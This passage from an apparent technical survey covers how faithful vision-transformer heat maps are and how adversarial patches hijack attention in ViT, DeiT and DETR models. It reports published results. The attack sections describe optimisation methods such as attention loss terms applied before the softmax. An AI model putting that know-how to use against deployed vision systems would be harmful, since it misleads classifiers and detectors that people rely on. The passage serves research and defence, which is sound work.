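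| Patches removed | Confidence, most important first | Confidence, least important first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The areas under the two curves are 0.275 and 0.7 when the horizontal axis is scaled from 0 to 1. Their difference, 0.425, is the map's faithfulness score. A random order would score about 0 on average, because reversing it gives another random order.

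Su and Luo ran this test on ViT-B/16, setting the 196 patches to zero one by one. They compared BiCAM, their own method, with rollout, the 2020 relevance method and AG-CAM, another method that weights attention by gradients:

| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Relevance with gradients | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
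| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout does worst on photographs that contain objects of two classes, as one would expect from a class-blind map. BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM is much smaller. On ImageNet, that lead comes entirely from the test that removes the least important patches first. AG-CAM did slightly better on the test that removes the most important patches first (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better). Su and Luo ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than these small differences.

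The score depends only on how the map ranks the patches, so a map with one bright spot and a map with gradual shading get the same score if their rankings match, although a viewer would read them quite differently. Redundancy is also a problem, because if either of two dogs is enough for the label "dog", removing the first changes little, even if the model was using both.

### What replaces a removed patch

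Removing a patch from an image means putting something else in its place. A photograph with black squares looks unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may collapse because of the squares rather than what they cover.

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the method of deleting patches matters, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They deleted patches in four ways. Three replaced the pixels with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, keeps the model from attending to the patch, so no artificial pixels enter the computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for three gradient-based methods and for a random order.

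| Replacement | Random order | Gradient rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When black squares covered the deleted patches, the heat maps did hardly better than a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse. Spreading confidence evenly over three classes would give an area under the curve of 0.333, so the black squares seem to have ruined the predictions almost at once, wherever they were placed. The methods differed clearly under attention masking. Grad-CAM and gradient rollout tied over the whole curve, but gradient rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117), which cover the patches a viewer notices most, although their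 confidence intervals overlap throughout.

Poolpol and colleagues used 116 test scans and a model that was only 57% accurate. They argue that a heat map should describe a weak model as faithfully as a strong one. That standard does apply to both, but the methods could still rank differently on a model with more stable predictions.

The choice of replacement for deleted pixels can change how explanation methods rank. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tests classifiers on wafer maps, small images that record which chips on a silicon wafer are defective. With deleted pixels set to zero, rollout on a small ViT had a deletion area of 0.221, by far the best of four pairs of model and method. With pixels from a blurred copy of the image instead, the area rose to 0.693 and rollout fell to third, behind Grad-CAM on two convolutional networks.

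On a wafer map, zero means "no chip here", so replacing a defect with zeros removes it cleanly, whereas blurring can leave traces of it. That is a good reason to prefer zeros for wafer maps, but it doesn't apply to photographs, where zero is black, an ordinary colour.

Another remedy is to remove the highlighted regions from the training images as well and train a new model on them, so that images with holes resemble its training data. Poolpol and colleagues cite a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that used this test, in which several methods did little better than random. But the retrained model may rely on different regions from the model that the heat maps were meant to explain.

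### Plausible maps that score badly

The wafer study also used MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with outlined defects. Rollout on the ViT overlapped best with the true defects (0.244, against 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other three models) but had the worst deletion score (0.770, against 0.413 to 0.671). An inspector would probably choose this map, although deleting what it marks affected the prediction least. The deletion score may be misleading, because the task was to tell good objects from defective ones, and a hole left by deletion could itself look like a defect and keep the model confident. The result also comes from a single training run of each model.

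Su and Luo's figures show the same divergence within one model. On ImageNet, the relevance method overlapped with objects much less than rollout did (0.20 against 0.36) but was more faithful. On VOC, reducing BiCAM's temperature from 2 to 1 cut its overlap from 0.37 to 0.105, while faithfulness only fell from 0.463 to 0.447. Increasing the temperature to 3 raised faithfulness to 0.490 but lowered overlap to 0.206. Su and Luo chose 2, which gave up some faithfulness for plausibility.

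Human gaze gives another measure of plausibility. Ayyar and colleagues used 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, for which an earlier experiment had recorded where people looked while identifying the architectural style. One score measures how well a heat map separates the places people looked at from the rest, with 0.5 as chance:

| Method | Agreement with gaze | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
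|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.702 | 0.345 | 0.848 |
| AttnLRP | 0.615 | 0.315 | 0.552 |
| RFEM, class version | 0.807 | 0.282 | 0.878 |

The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the most important patches first. AttnLRP beats rollout on deletion but does much worse on insertion, so two tests of faithfulness can rank methods differently from each other as well as from a comparison with human gaze. The class version of RFEM, the group's own method, leads on deletion, insertion and agreement with human gaze. On ImageNet, where the group contrasted the two deletion orders, AttnLRP scored highest at 8.69, followed by the class version of RFEM at 8.33.

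The same test included a baseline that places a blob in the middle of every image. This baseline deserves wider use. It scored 1.26 without using the model, compared with 0.02 for a random map. Photographers tend to put the object in the centre, so part of any method's score may come from that habit.

### Rankings across methods and architectures

Poolpol and colleagues also used attention masking to compare last-layer attention and rollout with versions of the gradient methods that don't use class information. Without that information, gradient rollout's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.409, close to the 0.407 for last-layer attention and 0.413 for rollout. A random order scored 0.512. The gradient method's advantage over plain attention therefore disappeared on this test, and it seems to have come from the class information.

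Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, asked whether a method that works well on convolutional networks also works well on transformers. They tested 13 methods on eight models with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each model, they ranked the methods by how often the brightest point of the map fell inside a box around the object. Across pairs of models, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.17 between the convolutional network ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation.

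Grad-CAM hit the box in 98% of images on ResNet-50 and 93% on ViT-B/16, but in only 55% on EfficientViT-B2. The boxes are large and usually central, so a random point would hit them about 60% of the time, and Rollout's 64% on ViT-B/16 is barely better than chance.

The correlation of 0.35 is about plausibility, because a box around the object shows where the object is, not what the model used. It also leaves out rollout and AttnLRP, which the researchers could apply only to ViT-B/16. The models differ in size (about 9 to 88 million parameters) as well as architecture, so architecture may not be the only cause of the differences.

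The benchmark tested faithfulness with faithfulness correlation, which measures whether hiding small sets of pixels changes the output more when those pixels have higher values on the heat map. Average scores for all methods and models lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no evidence of a difference between methods (p = 0.57).

The settings probably explain much of this. Each run changed 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or about one pixel per patch in ViT-B/16 if the pixels are spread at random. Each set of pixels then covers the image almost evenly, so the sum of its heat-map values hardly varies between runs. There were also only 20 runs per image. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the benchmark reports 0.22 to 0.25. The scores look like noise, so they are weak evidence about whether the heat maps are faithful.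 Nishankar and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to this configuration.

A second measure, which hid larger sets of pixels, varied more but changed sign between models. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT, a transformer that combines local and global attention. The differences between methods narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The benchmark also took the absolute value of every map, which makes evidence against a class look like evidence for it and disadvantages signed methods such as AttnLRP.

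### Whether attention is an explanation

The dispute over attention as an explanation began with language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the attention weights of words with two other measures of importance, the gradient and the change in output when they removed a word. Attention agreed only weakly with these two measures, which agreed well with each other.

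Jain and Wallace tried to change the attention weights without changing the prediction, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals. They often succeeded. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) illustrates this with an example adapted from their paper, in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden. The model originally attends to the word "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, but it gives a similar output with a different set of weights. Jain and Wallace argue that if both sets lead to the same answer, it's hard to claim that the original set explains it.

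Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them. A trained model can't produce arbitrary weights for one sentence, because the same parameters produce the weights for every other sentence. A stricter test trains a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative weights perform less reliably than the learned ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but couldn't produce clearly different attention for either task.

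Part of the disagreement between attention and removal follows from the attention formula. Take a single head whose output goes straight to a linear classifier. Let aᵢ be the attention weight of patch i and sᵢ the class score that its value vector would produce alone. The class score is then y = Σ aᵢsᵢ. If we remove patch i and let the softmax share out its weight among the others, the score falls by

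aᵢ(sᵢ − y) / (1 − aᵢ)

The fall depends on the weight, but also on how far the patch's own score lies from the average. In this example, y = 1:

| Patch | Attention weight | Own score | Weight × own score | Fall in y after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| c | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.75 |

Patch a receives half the attention, but removing it doesn't change the class score y, because the other two patches average to the same score. Removing c raises y, which attention weights can't show because they are never negative. The fourth column, the weight times its gradient, gives the fall in y if we set a patch's value vector to zero without redistributing its weight. Even in one head, then, "removing a patch" can mean two different things, depending on whether its weight is redistributed.

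In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) mathematically compare attention with explanation methods based on gradients or altered inputs. Ayyar and colleagues summarise the result as showing that attention and these methods give related but distinct explanations, which often complement each other. They favour the compromise that attention can be an explanation of a model's behaviour without being the only one.

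The gap between weight and effect also applies to vision transformers, which use the same formula, but the argument from alternative weights applies less well. Patches on one dog often have similar values, so moving weight from its ear to its back may leave the output unchanged. This would make the exact bright spot arbitrary, but it wouldn't show that the dog was unimportant. Another difference is that Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, which read text word by word. In a vision transformer with many layers, changing the weights in one layer may do little because the class token already holds the information or can gather it in a later layer.

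Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies at least as strongly to images, because every layer's weights depend on tokens that earlier weights have shaped. Attention transfer trains whole models with a given attention pattern, so it provides the kind of evidence they asked for, though not about any single map. In the MRI study, last-layer attention identified influential patches better than chance. Attention weights can therefore carry some information about importance, but they don't measure it.

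### Stability under small changes

If a tiny change to an image moves the bright spots on its heat map without changing the prediction, a reader has little reason to trust either map. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much maps change when the image changes slightly. On ViT-B/16, rollout was the most stable method, with a score of 0.09 (lower is better), compared with 0.93 for AttnLRP and 1.94 for Grad-CAM. But rollout's maps were also nearly flat, so there was little in them that could change.

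In the wafer study, DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the most stable Grad-CAM maps by median similarity (about 0.99). But the maps highlighted much the same corner for most wafers and had almost no correlation with the defects. A map that ignores the image is perfectly stable, so stability is useful evidence only if the map has also passed another test.

Hu and colleagues claimed in 2024 that they could make a vision transformer's heat maps robust. Their method adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and passes the result to the transformer. It can average the maps from several such samples. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce the results. They altered ImageNet photographs by at most 8/255 of the pixel range, choosing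 the changes to mislead the model, and checked how well the heat maps still outlined the objects:

| Model and map | Overlap without denoising | Overlap with denoising |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, last-layer attention | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| ViT, rollout | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| ViT, relevance with gradients | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| DeiT, last-layer attention | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| DeiT, rollout | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| DeiT, relevance with gradients | 0.46 | 0.60 |

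The general trend held up, but the gains were mostly small and didn't appear everywhere. Kurek and colleagues suggest that denoising helps less with maps that don't use gradients. This fits the results for DeiT but not for ViT, where rollout gained as much as the relevance method. Several of the original study's scores for older methods were much higher than the replication's. Grad-CAM's overlap score, for instance, was 0.58 in the original and 0.42 in the replication. The replicators had only an outdated version of the code, which may account for some of this. Denoising made some methods more than ten times slower, and the replicators reject the claim that it is efficient.

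Kurek and colleagues also checked two theorems from Hu's group about when the method guarantees robustness. They found a counterexample to one and considered the proof of the other insufficient, then proved revised versions of both.

The word "faithful" in the original title is misleading. The paper's definition requires that the most highlighted patches largely stay the same and the prediction changes little for all images within a certain distance of the input. Kurek and colleagues point out that this is robustness. A transformer could meet the definition with a map that always marks the same irrelevant corner. The experiment in the table doesn't measure faithfulness either, because it compares the maps with object outlines.

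### What a reader may infer from each map

A raw attention map shows only how much weight one query gave each position in one layer and head. To judge how much those positions contributed to the token, a reader also needs the lengths of their value vectors. Testing whether the prediction depended on them requires removing them, preferably by masking attention to them in every layer, and comparing the result with the removal of the same number of random patches.

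A rollout map is evidence that the attention matrices, averaged over heads, contain strong routes from the highlighted patches to the class token. It isn't evidence for one class over another, whatever further tests it passes. A deletion test can support the claim that the highlighted patches mattered to the prediction, provided that deleting patches in the map's order lowers the model's score faster than deleting them in random order or from the centre outward. The map's stability isn't evidence that those patches mattered.

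A reader may infer from a gradient-weighted map that slightly more attention to the marked patches would have raised the score of the chosen class, as far as the method's approximations hold. Claiming that removing those patches would lower the score requires a deletion test, ideally with two kinds of replacement, because a result that holds only for black squares may be caused by the squares themselves. Readers can also compare the maps for two objects in one photograph, and draw the map for a copy of the model with random weights. Poolpol and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some heat maps hardly depend on the model's parameters. A map that looks much the same with random weights can't show what the model has learned.

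The averages in this section don't establish that any single map is faithful. In the building photographs, rollout's deletion area averaged 0.345 with a standard deviation of 0.179, so the method was far more faithful on some images than on others. A claim about one photograph therefore needs a test on that photograph. For ViT-B/16, removing all 196 patches one at a time in both orders takes fewer than 400 runs of the model.

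## How an adversarial patch draws attention to itself

An adversarial patch replaces part of an image, as a deletion test does, but with pixels an attacker has optimised to make the model fail instead of something neutral. In ViT-B/16, a patch that fills one square of the grid covers 0.5% of the image and determines one of the 197 tokens. Its content can reach the other tokens only through attention.

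The defence paper *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes the attack as an attention hijack, in which the patch's token takes a growing share of the attention weight and so influences the class token. But a patch can also do damage without gaining attention weight, by passing on harmful values. These mechanisms need different defences, and many experiments on adversarial patches don't distinguish between them.

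### One key against 196 others

Suppose a query's scores with 196 tokens are all 0, and its score with the patch is s. The softmax gives the patch a weight of

eˢ / (eˢ + 196)

| Score of the patch | Share of the query's attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 5.3 | 50% |
| 7.5 | 90% |
| 9.9 | 99% |

As a key's score rises, its share of the attention weight barely changes at first and then climbs steeply. A key of ordinary length can reach these high scores. If the entries of a query and a key have a typical size of 1, each vector has a length of about 8. A key that points in the same direction as the query then scores 8 × 8 / 8 = 8, which is enough for 94% of the weight.

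To affect the whole image, though, the attacker needs one key that matches nearly every query. Natural attention sinks show that trained models can produce such keys.

### When one key can match most queries

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with artificial tokens. Each entry of a token was a random number with mean μ and variance 1. They multiplied the tokens by −w to get the queries and by w to get the keys. The attacker could change each entry of one token by at most ε, and succeeded if more than 95% of the queries gave that token at least 99% of their attention weight.

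The attack needed a smaller ε when w was larger, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when μ was further from zero. A short calculation shows why. For positive μ, lowering every entry of the attacked token by ε raises its score with a typical query by about

ε × w² × μ × √d

With w = 1, μ = 1 and d = 64, a change of 1 per entry raises the score by 8. The increase becomes 32 if w doubles, or 16 if d quadruples instead.

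The mean matters because the queries cluster around −wμ and the keys around wμ, so a larger μ moves the clusters apart without widening either one. For example, if the vectors have a single entry and the queries are −4, −3 and −2, a key moved to −2 has products of 8, 6 and 4 with them, so it gains with all three. If the queries are −1, 0 and 1, the products are 2, 0 and −2, so the key's gain with one query cancels its loss with another.

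Lovisotto and colleagues argue that trained models meet these conditions. The normalisation step before attention adds a learned shift, so tokens usually don't average to zero, and separate biases can push queries and keys further apart. Training also increases the largest singular value of the query-key matrix. In the first layer it was 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, compared with 0.8 before training.

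However, large singular values don't predict how easily a model fails. DeiT-B had larger ones than ViT-B in all six layers that the researchers list, yet it withstood their patches better. A direction with a large singular value may not help an attacker much if the pixels of one patch can't move the token far along it.

### Why ordinary attacks underuse the weights

An ordinary attack uses the gradient to change the pixels in the direction that most increases the classification error. A pixel can affect an attention output through its image patch's value vector or through the attention weights, so the gradient has two parts. Lovisotto and colleagues found that, in the early and middle layers of ViT and DeiT models, the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part through the values.

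An attack that follows the gradient works mainly on the values, largely because of the softmax. If a patch has weight a, the derivative of that weight with respect to the patch's score is a(1 − a). For a weight of 1/197 the derivative is 0.005, so raising the score by 0.1 adds only about 0.0005 to the weight. The gradient is this small even though raising the score by 5.3 would give the patch about half the attention.

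The factor of 20 doesn't hold in every layer. Averaged over 100 images, the part through the weights was about a quarter the size of the other part in ViT-B's last layer, and nearly half its size in the last layer of a smaller ViT.

Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, adds a loss term that rewards higher query-key scores for the patch. The term uses the scores before the softmax, so its gradient doesn't shrink when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. One version covers all queries, and another covers only the class token's.

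### Results with one patch in the corner

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a 16-pixel patch in the top left corner, exactly covering one square of the grid. The attacker had full access to the model. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of images the model still classified correctly under attack. "Attention term" is the version for the class token. Momentum is a standard addition to the optimisation that carries earlier steps over into later ones.

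| Model | No attack | Ordinary attack | With attention term | Ordinary attack, momentum | With attention term, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | – | 49.0 | – |

The attention term made the attack on ViT-B much stronger, but momentum alone did nearly as much. On DeiT-B, momentum lowered accuracy by 19 points, while the attention term lowered it by only 2. Ordinary attacks were therefore weak partly because of poor optimisation in general, so their weakness isn't all evidence that they neglect the route through the attention weights.

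The version that covers all queries was less reliable. With momentum, it weakened the attack on DeiT-B, raising accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%. With the patch in the centre of the image, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 28.5%.

The choice of layer also mattered. When the attention term was restricted to one layer of ViT-B, the model's accuracy under attack was 0.0% for the first layer but 39.1% for the second. The second-layer result was far worse for the attacker than using no attention term. Pixels that draw attention in a given layer aren't necessarily the ones that do the most damage.

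Smaller patches had less effect. An 8-by-8-pixel patch, which covers 0.13% of the image, left ViT-B with 50.1% accuracy and DeiT-B with 65.3%. Access to the model also mattered. A random search that used no gradients left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy even with the full-size patch.

### Missed objects in DETR

DETR (Detection Transformer) finds objects and draws boxes around them. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of tokens, and a transformer then compares these tokens and predicts the boxes. Lovisotto and colleagues measured DETR's mean average precision (mAP) on 100 COCO photographs. This score combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how closely its boxes fit. They left out boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so the scores reflect the patch's effect on the rest of the scene.

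The table gives mAP for a 64-pixel patch, which covered less than 0.64% of the image. The ordinary attack optimized the patch to make the model classify objects as background. The attention-only attack optimized it to raise one token's scores in the first encoder layer, without using the detections.

| Convolutional network | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
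| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

In the worst case, an attack on attention alone reduced precision from 54.4 to 2.1. It beat the ordinary attack in 9 of the 12 combinations of four models and three patch sizes. The three exceptions all used ResNet-50 and one of the two smaller patch sizes. Combining the two attacks was more effective than the ordinary attack in every setting.

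### Redirected attention and harmful content

A simplified example shows how the two routes combine. Suppose the 196 other tokens have an average score of 2 for the correct class, and the adversarial patch has attention weight a and class score p. The result for one query is ap + 2(1 − a).

| Situation | Weight of the patch | Patch's own score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1/197 | 0 | 1.99 |
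| Redirected attention only | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Harmful content only | 1/197 | −100 | 1.48 |
| Both | 0.99 | −100 | −98.98 |

An adversarial patch that draws attention away from the rest of the image removes the evidence for the correct class, even if the patch itself contributes nothing. If the patch receives only the usual attention weight, its value vector must be extreme to do harm, and layer normalisation limits how extreme it can be. When a patch both draws extra attention and carries a harmful value vector, the added weight multiplies the harm.

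The attention-only attack on DETR comes closest to testing redirection by itself, because its objective didn't include the model's output. It shows that a patch built to draw attention can ruin detection. But the same pixels also determine the patch's value vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the content that the redirected queries received.

Lovisotto and colleagues also replaced the attacked token with its counterpart from the unaltered image. For the ResNet-101 model, this raised precision under the attention-only attack from 2.1 to 50.7, close to the original 54.4, but under the ordinary attack only from 31.8 to 33.4. Nearly all the damage from the attention-only attack therefore passed through one token out of at least 625, while the ordinary attack spread its damage over several. The replacement seems to have restored both the token's key and its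 value, so the test shows which token carried the damage but not how much came through each. Restoring the key while keeping the altered value would separate the two effects.

The attention term hardly helped when the attacker had to make the model choose one particular wrong class. On ViT-B, the attack with momentum succeeded 42.7% of the time without the term and 43.6% with it. This may be because redirecting attention can remove evidence for the right class, but support for a particular wrong class has to come from the values the patch passes on. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest instead that the attack may need a different balance between its two goals.

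In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also added an attention term, but they applied it to the weights after the softmax. Most of the attack's strength on DeiT-B came from the ordinary goal, since adding the attention term and correcting for conflicts between the two lowered robust accuracy only from 22.1% to 19.0%. Without that correction, accuracy was 63.5%, so an attack that draws attention can be far weaker than one that ignores it.

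Patches can draw attention even when the attack isn't designed to attract it. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, used an ordinary attack, and their rollout maps still showed high attention at the patch. They also used gradients to measure how strongly the output for the correct class depended on each pixel. In DeiT-small, the patch accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient, about four times its share of the image, compared with 0.42% in ResNet-50. The largest gradient lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues note that the gradient in DeiT still fell mainly on the object.

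Their best evidence that attention matters comes from Mixer, a network that cuts images into patches as ViT does but has no attention module. An adversarial patch fooled it in about 31% of cases, a rate similar to a ResNet's and well below the transformers'. Swin, which limits attention to local windows, was also about as hard to fool as convolutional networks. These architectures differ in other ways, but Mixer's result makes it unlikely that cutting images into patches fully explains the transformers' vulnerability. Gu and colleagues also report that smoothing the attention weights made transformers harder to fool.

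When a heat map highlights an adversarial patch, the highlight may correctly explain the prediction, unlike one on a natural sink in empty sky, because the patch did change the prediction. A map can also fail to show the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues found successful attacks in which the last layer's attention map changed only slightly, because the patch had drawn attention in earlier layers.

### Moving the patch by one pixel

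Gu and colleagues measured the fooling rate, which is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turned into errors. They made a patch for one position, moved it, and tested it again without adjusting it:

| Movement of the patch | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.27% | 2.54% | 0.06% |
| 16 pixels, one full square | 8.43% | 29.15% | 0.31% |
| 32 pixels, two full squares | 4.26% | 18.19% | 0.48% |

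At their original positions, patches fooled DeiT-small in 61.5% of cases and DeiT-tiny in 63.3%. Shifting them by one pixel removed almost all of the effect. The projection from pixels to tokens has a separate weight for every pixel position, so after the shift every pixel is multiplied by a different weight. One column of pixels also moves into the neighbouring square.

Shifting the patch by exactly one square keeps its pixels in the same places within the square, so the resulting token has the same content and differs only in its position vector. Gu and colleagues describe such patches as still highly effective. The shifted patch kept nearly half of its original effect on DeiT-tiny but only about a seventh on DeiT-small, so their description is too strong for DeiT-small. The alignment effect confirms that the damage depends on the exact token a patch produces, but a token determines both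 a key and a value, so the damage could come through either.

An attack can succeed even when the patch isn't aligned with the model's grid of squares. Patches made for random positions, where they could straddle several squares, still had a fooling rate of 47.9% on DeiT-small. A patch loses its effect after a small shift because the attacker optimised it for one place. Most of these patches also failed on other images and other models, so the high fooling rates apply to an attacker who can tailor the patch to a known image, model and position.

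### Whether transformers are weaker than convolutional networks

Gu and colleagues found that adversarial patches fool vision transformers more often than convolutional networks. They trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 with the same settings, and one patch fooled DeiT-small 61.5% of the time and ResNet-50 30.6% of the time. With four patches, the rates were 100% and 87.2%. Early studies had reported that vision transformers resist attacks better, often crediting their ability to relate distant parts of an image, but those studies mostly used faint noise over the whole image.

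Natural corruptions such as blur or noise reversed the ranking. When they covered all 196 patches, DeiT-small misclassified 38.9% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 49.8%. Gu and colleagues' attention maps suggest that DeiT gives corrupted patches little weight. The ability to weight patches differently lets a model ignore useless ones, but it also allows a carefully made patch to gain weight.

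Fu and colleagues varied how much of the image an attack could change and by how much. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| What the attacker could change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.1% of its range | 53.7% | 35.0% |
| One patch, by up to 8/255 of the range | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 0.05% of pixels, all in one patch | 69.0% | 57.0% |
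| 0.5% of pixels, spread over all patches | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% of pixels, all in one patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| One whole patch, without limits | 6.3% | 24.0% |

The transformer did worse only when strong changes filled most of one patch. The shape of the softmax may explain this. A faint or sparse change may raise the patch's score too little to greatly increase the attention it receives, while changing the whole patch can move its key far enough to push the score past the steep part of the curve. Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

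Model size also matters. Against a single patch, DeiT-B and ResNet-152 were almost equally accurate, at 22.1% and 22.6%. Against four patches, DeiT-B did slightly worse.

The two groups disagree about whether faint patches affect DeiT-tiny or ResNet-18 more. With changes limited to about 8/255, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-tiny in 11.2% of cases and ResNet-18 in 2.9%. With the same limit, Fu and colleagues reduced DeiT-tiny to 57.6% accuracy and ResNet-18 to 45.3%, from almost equal starting accuracies. Training may explain part of the disagreement, since Fu's group used the published models and Gu's group trained its own with matched settings. In another of Gu's tests, the fooling rate for one small ResNet rose from 51.3% with one kind of normalisation to 71.1% with a second kind added.

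Position is another likely cause. Gu and colleagues found that patches worked about equally well anywhere in the image against DeiT-tiny but worked best near the centre against ResNet-18, even when the object was in a corner. Fu and colleagues placed each patch on a square that seemed important to the model, which hurts a ResNet more than an average position does. In Lovisotto's results with momentum, ResNet-50 kept 49.0% accuracy with a patch in the corner but only 31.1% with one in the centre. ViT-B and DeiT-B still did worse than ResNet-50 with a patch in the centre, at 0.2% and 11.7% with the attention term, so moving the patch to the centre narrows the gap but does not close it.

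### Tests on newer detectors and encoders

The experiments above date from 2021 and 2022. Two later studies attack attention in newer models, but they add faint noise to the whole image. They therefore test how sensitive attention is to such noise, and provide less evidence about whether a single patch can draw attention to itself.

In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested eight detection transformers on COCO. They designed their attack only to disturb the attention of tokens on objects, and it changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The attack reduced the mAP of a DETR model with ResNet-50 from 42.1 to 0.97, while random noise of the same strength reduced it only to 39.9.

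The study also supports the vanishing-gradient explanation. Applying the same goal to the attention weights instead of the scores before the softmax lowered mAP only to 7.96. A second goal, which reversed the order of the scores, lowered mAP to 1.28 when applied before the softmax and to 7.45 when applied after it.

The strongest attack on this DETR model was designed to equalize the attention weights across all tokens, so detection can collapse without any one token dominating attention. In newer detectors with deformable attention, each query attends to only a few sampled locations. No key is available to all queries, so one patch can't capture them all directly. Whole-image noise still reduced the score of one such detector, which used a Swin-L network, from 56.8 to 1.44.

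Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself. Their design can't establish this, because noise that changes the attention scores also changes the values and the features that enter the transformer. Attacking attention also wasn't always much better than attacking the detections. For a detector built on EVA, with about a billion parameters, attacking attention reduced mAP to 11.6, compared with 12.2 for the earlier attack AFOG. For a detector built on ConvNeXt, AFOG was very slightly stronger.

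Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, compared noise that disturbs attention with noise that disturbs a model's final features. They used CLIP and DINOv2 encoders, among others:

| Task | No attack | Attention attacked | Final features attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning score (higher is better) | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
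| Segmentation, DINOv2 ViT-B (mIoU, higher is better) | 0.450 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| Depth error, DINOv2 ViT-B (lower is better) | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 |

The ranking reversed for classification. On ViT-B/16, attacking attention succeeded on 86.4% of images and attacking the features on 97.9%. Silva and colleagues suggest that captions, outlines and depth depend on relations between places in the image, while a label depends more on the image's overall representation.

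The attack targeted only the attention between patch tokens in the last layer. In a ViT that classifies from the class token, those weights can't affect the label, because they change only patch tokens that no later layer uses. The 86.4% success rate must therefore come from other changes the noise caused in earlier layers. Segmentation and depth models use the final patch tokens, so the disturbed weights could have contributed directly to their errors.

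## Misleading words in images and defences against redirected attention

A typographic attack requires only a pen and paper, whereas adversarial patches work best when the attacker has access to the model and can optimise the pixels for each image. If someone writes "taxi" on a sticky note and puts it beside a clock, a model such as CLIP may classify the photograph as a taxi. The captions in CLIP's training data probably often repeat words that appear in the picture, so recognising those words helps the model in training.

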